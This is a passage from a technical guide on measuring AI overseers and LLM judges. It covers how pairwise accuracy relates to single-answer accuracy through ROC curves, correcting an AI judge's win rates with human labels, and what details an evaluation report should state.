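Some tests give an overseer two answers, one sound and one faulty, and record how often it picks the sound one. This rate, called pairwise accuracy, is evidence of skill because the overseer makes the comparison itself and the correct choice is known. However, it measures a different skill from deciding whether to accept a single answer.

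Suppose the overseer gives every answer a suspicion score and picks the less suspicious one in each pair. To judge single answers, it needs a threshold and rejects any answer that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

The area under this curve equals the pairwise accuracy for randomly chosen pairs, with tied scores counting as half. If the threshold is set at the score of a sound answer, the height of the curve at that point is the share of faulty answers that score above it. This share is also the chance that the overseer would choose correctly between that sound answer and a random faulty one. Its average over all the sound answers is therefore both the area under the curve and the pairwise accuracy.

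For example, if three faulty answers score 9, 6 and 4 and three sound ones score 7, 3 and 2, the faulty answer has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs. The ROC curve has a height of 1/3 over the first third of the false-alarm axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 1/9 + 2/3, which is also 7/9.

Researchers who study perception use the same equivalence. *Spatial selectivity in visual detection suffers when attention is divided* calculates the area from people's yes-or-no answers and how sure they were, noting that under reasonable assumptions it matches the share correct in a forced choice. *Forgetting in visual working memory* gives a formula for the area when scores follow normal curves. If the two curves have equal spread, it becomes

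pairwise accuracy = Φ(*d*/√2)

where *d* is the distance between the average scores of faulty and sound answers, in standard deviations. This is the formula that earlier linked a win rate to an effect size. When half of the answers are faulty, the best threshold lies midway between the two averages, and

best accuracy on single answers = Φ(*d*/2)

| Pairwise accuracy | Best accuracy on single answers |
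|---|---|
| 60% | 57% |
| 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 95% |

In the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, model judges chose the correct one of two answers 76% of the time. If their impressions of correct and faulty answers followed normal curves of equal width, judges shown one answer at a time could accept or reject it correctly at most about 69% of the time, and less often if the threshold for acceptance were badly placed. Pairs are easier because the judge sees two answers and knows that exactly one is faulty.

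If only one answer in ten is faulty, the overseer with 76% pairwise accuracy could judge about 90.1% of single answers correctly, barely more than the 90% it would get by approving every answer.

The gap between an overseer's skill at comparing two answers and its skill at judging one alone can be much wider when both answers in a pair address the same question. Suppose an overseer gives the faulty answer a score of 10 and the sound answer 11 on one question, then 20 and 21 on the next, and so on. It always picks the sound answer from a pair, but no single threshold separates sound answers from faulty ones across questions. Pairwise tests suit a system that has to choose the best of several answers. If an overseer will accept or reject one answer at a time, the experimenter should test it that way.

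### Correcting an AI judge with human labels

A small labelled sample can also correct the votes of an AI judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose that an AI judge prefers A in a share *p* of comparisons. On a smaller sample, people vote too, which makes it possible to estimate two rates:

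- *q*₁ is how often the judge prefers A when people prefer A.
- *q*₀ is how often the judge prefers B when people prefer B.

Then

corrected win rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

If the two rates are equal, this reverses the earlier formula for raters who make random mistakes. Allowing the rates to differ also corrects for a judge that favours one overseer.

For example, an AI judge prefers A to B in 54% of 1,000 comparisons, which looks like a small but significant win for A. In a sample where people preferred A 100 times and B 100 times, the judge agreed with 90 of the votes for A and 70 of the votes for B. Corrected for these errors, A's win rate is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24/0.6, or 40%, so people probably prefer B.

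The correction has a wide margin of error because the judge's error rates come from only 200 human votes. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 51%. Even an unlimited number of AI votes would leave a margin of about 10 points. Asking people to vote on 200 random comparisons and ignoring the AI judge would give a margin of about 7 points, so in this case using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

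Lee and colleagues work out when the AI judge is worth using. A judge that is equally reliable in both directions has to agree with people at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited AI votes and a true win rate of 50%. The required agreement rises as the true win rate moves further from 50%.

One test of the method used Arena votes for six old chat models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Each of its 100 trials used a random tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to test the result. The correction brought the average error in the win rates close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. However, those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and none of the seven judges assessed on Arena data was reliable enough to beat human votes alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another set of chat comparisons,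 GPT-4.1 mini was reliable enough.

The method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both samples. This was true in the Arena test because both samples came from the same votes, but it may not hold when a developer reuses old error rates for a new overseer. Suppose people still prefer A 40% of the time, but A now writes longer critiques, which the judge favors. If *q*₁ has risen to 0.95 and *q*₀ has fallen to 0.6, the judge prefers A in 62% of comparisons. Correcting with the old rates gives 53%, which wrongly makes A the winner. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for short and long answers, which would help if the developer knows which features influence the judge.

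The samples can differ in how often people prefer A, which is an advantage over the method from Zhou and colleagues, which adjusts the human win rate using AI votes and needs a random sample of the same comparisons. Suppose people prefer A in 75% of an unrepresentative sample but in only 50% of all comparisons. With the original error rates and α set to 1, that method gives 60%, while the correction gives the correct 50%. When the sample is random, Zhou and colleagues' method is the better choice because, with a well-chosen α, its estimate is at least as precise as one from the human votes alone, apart from small errors in estimating α.

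Both studies treated human preference as the truth. If people prefer longer critiques regardless of their content, a perfect correction will recover that preference. To estimate accuracy, the labels must record whether each overseer's verdict was correct, and the AI judge must assess the same thing. If the judge's error rates are the same for both overseers, it will understate the accuracy gap, just as the judges that Collot and colleagues described understated differences between models. A judge that recognises 90% of correct verdicts and 70% of incorrect ones would make a true gap of 10 points appear as 6.

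### What a report should state

Readers can't make most of these calculations from a percentage alone. The table shows what a report should include, using the 300-program example with some invented details added.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Opponent | Overseer B, with its version and instructions |
| Items | 300 programs drawn at random from one month's work, of which 90 were faulty |
| Raters | 60 professional programmers, five votes each, who did not know which overseer wrote which critique |
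| Tie rule | Raters had to choose |
| Vote counts | 182 for A, 118 for B |
| Labelled results | Both right on 210, only A on 36, only B on 18, neither on 36 |
| Sensitivity | A 66 of 90 (73%), B 54 of 90 (60%) |
| False-alarm rate | A 30 of 210 (14%), B 36 of 210 (17%) |

If raters can call ties, the report should give separate counts for "both good" and "both bad". It should also state who supplied the labels, whether they had seen the critiques, and how the experimenter chose the items to label. Publishing each vote with the verdicts and labels would let readers check whether raters chose the overseer that was right.
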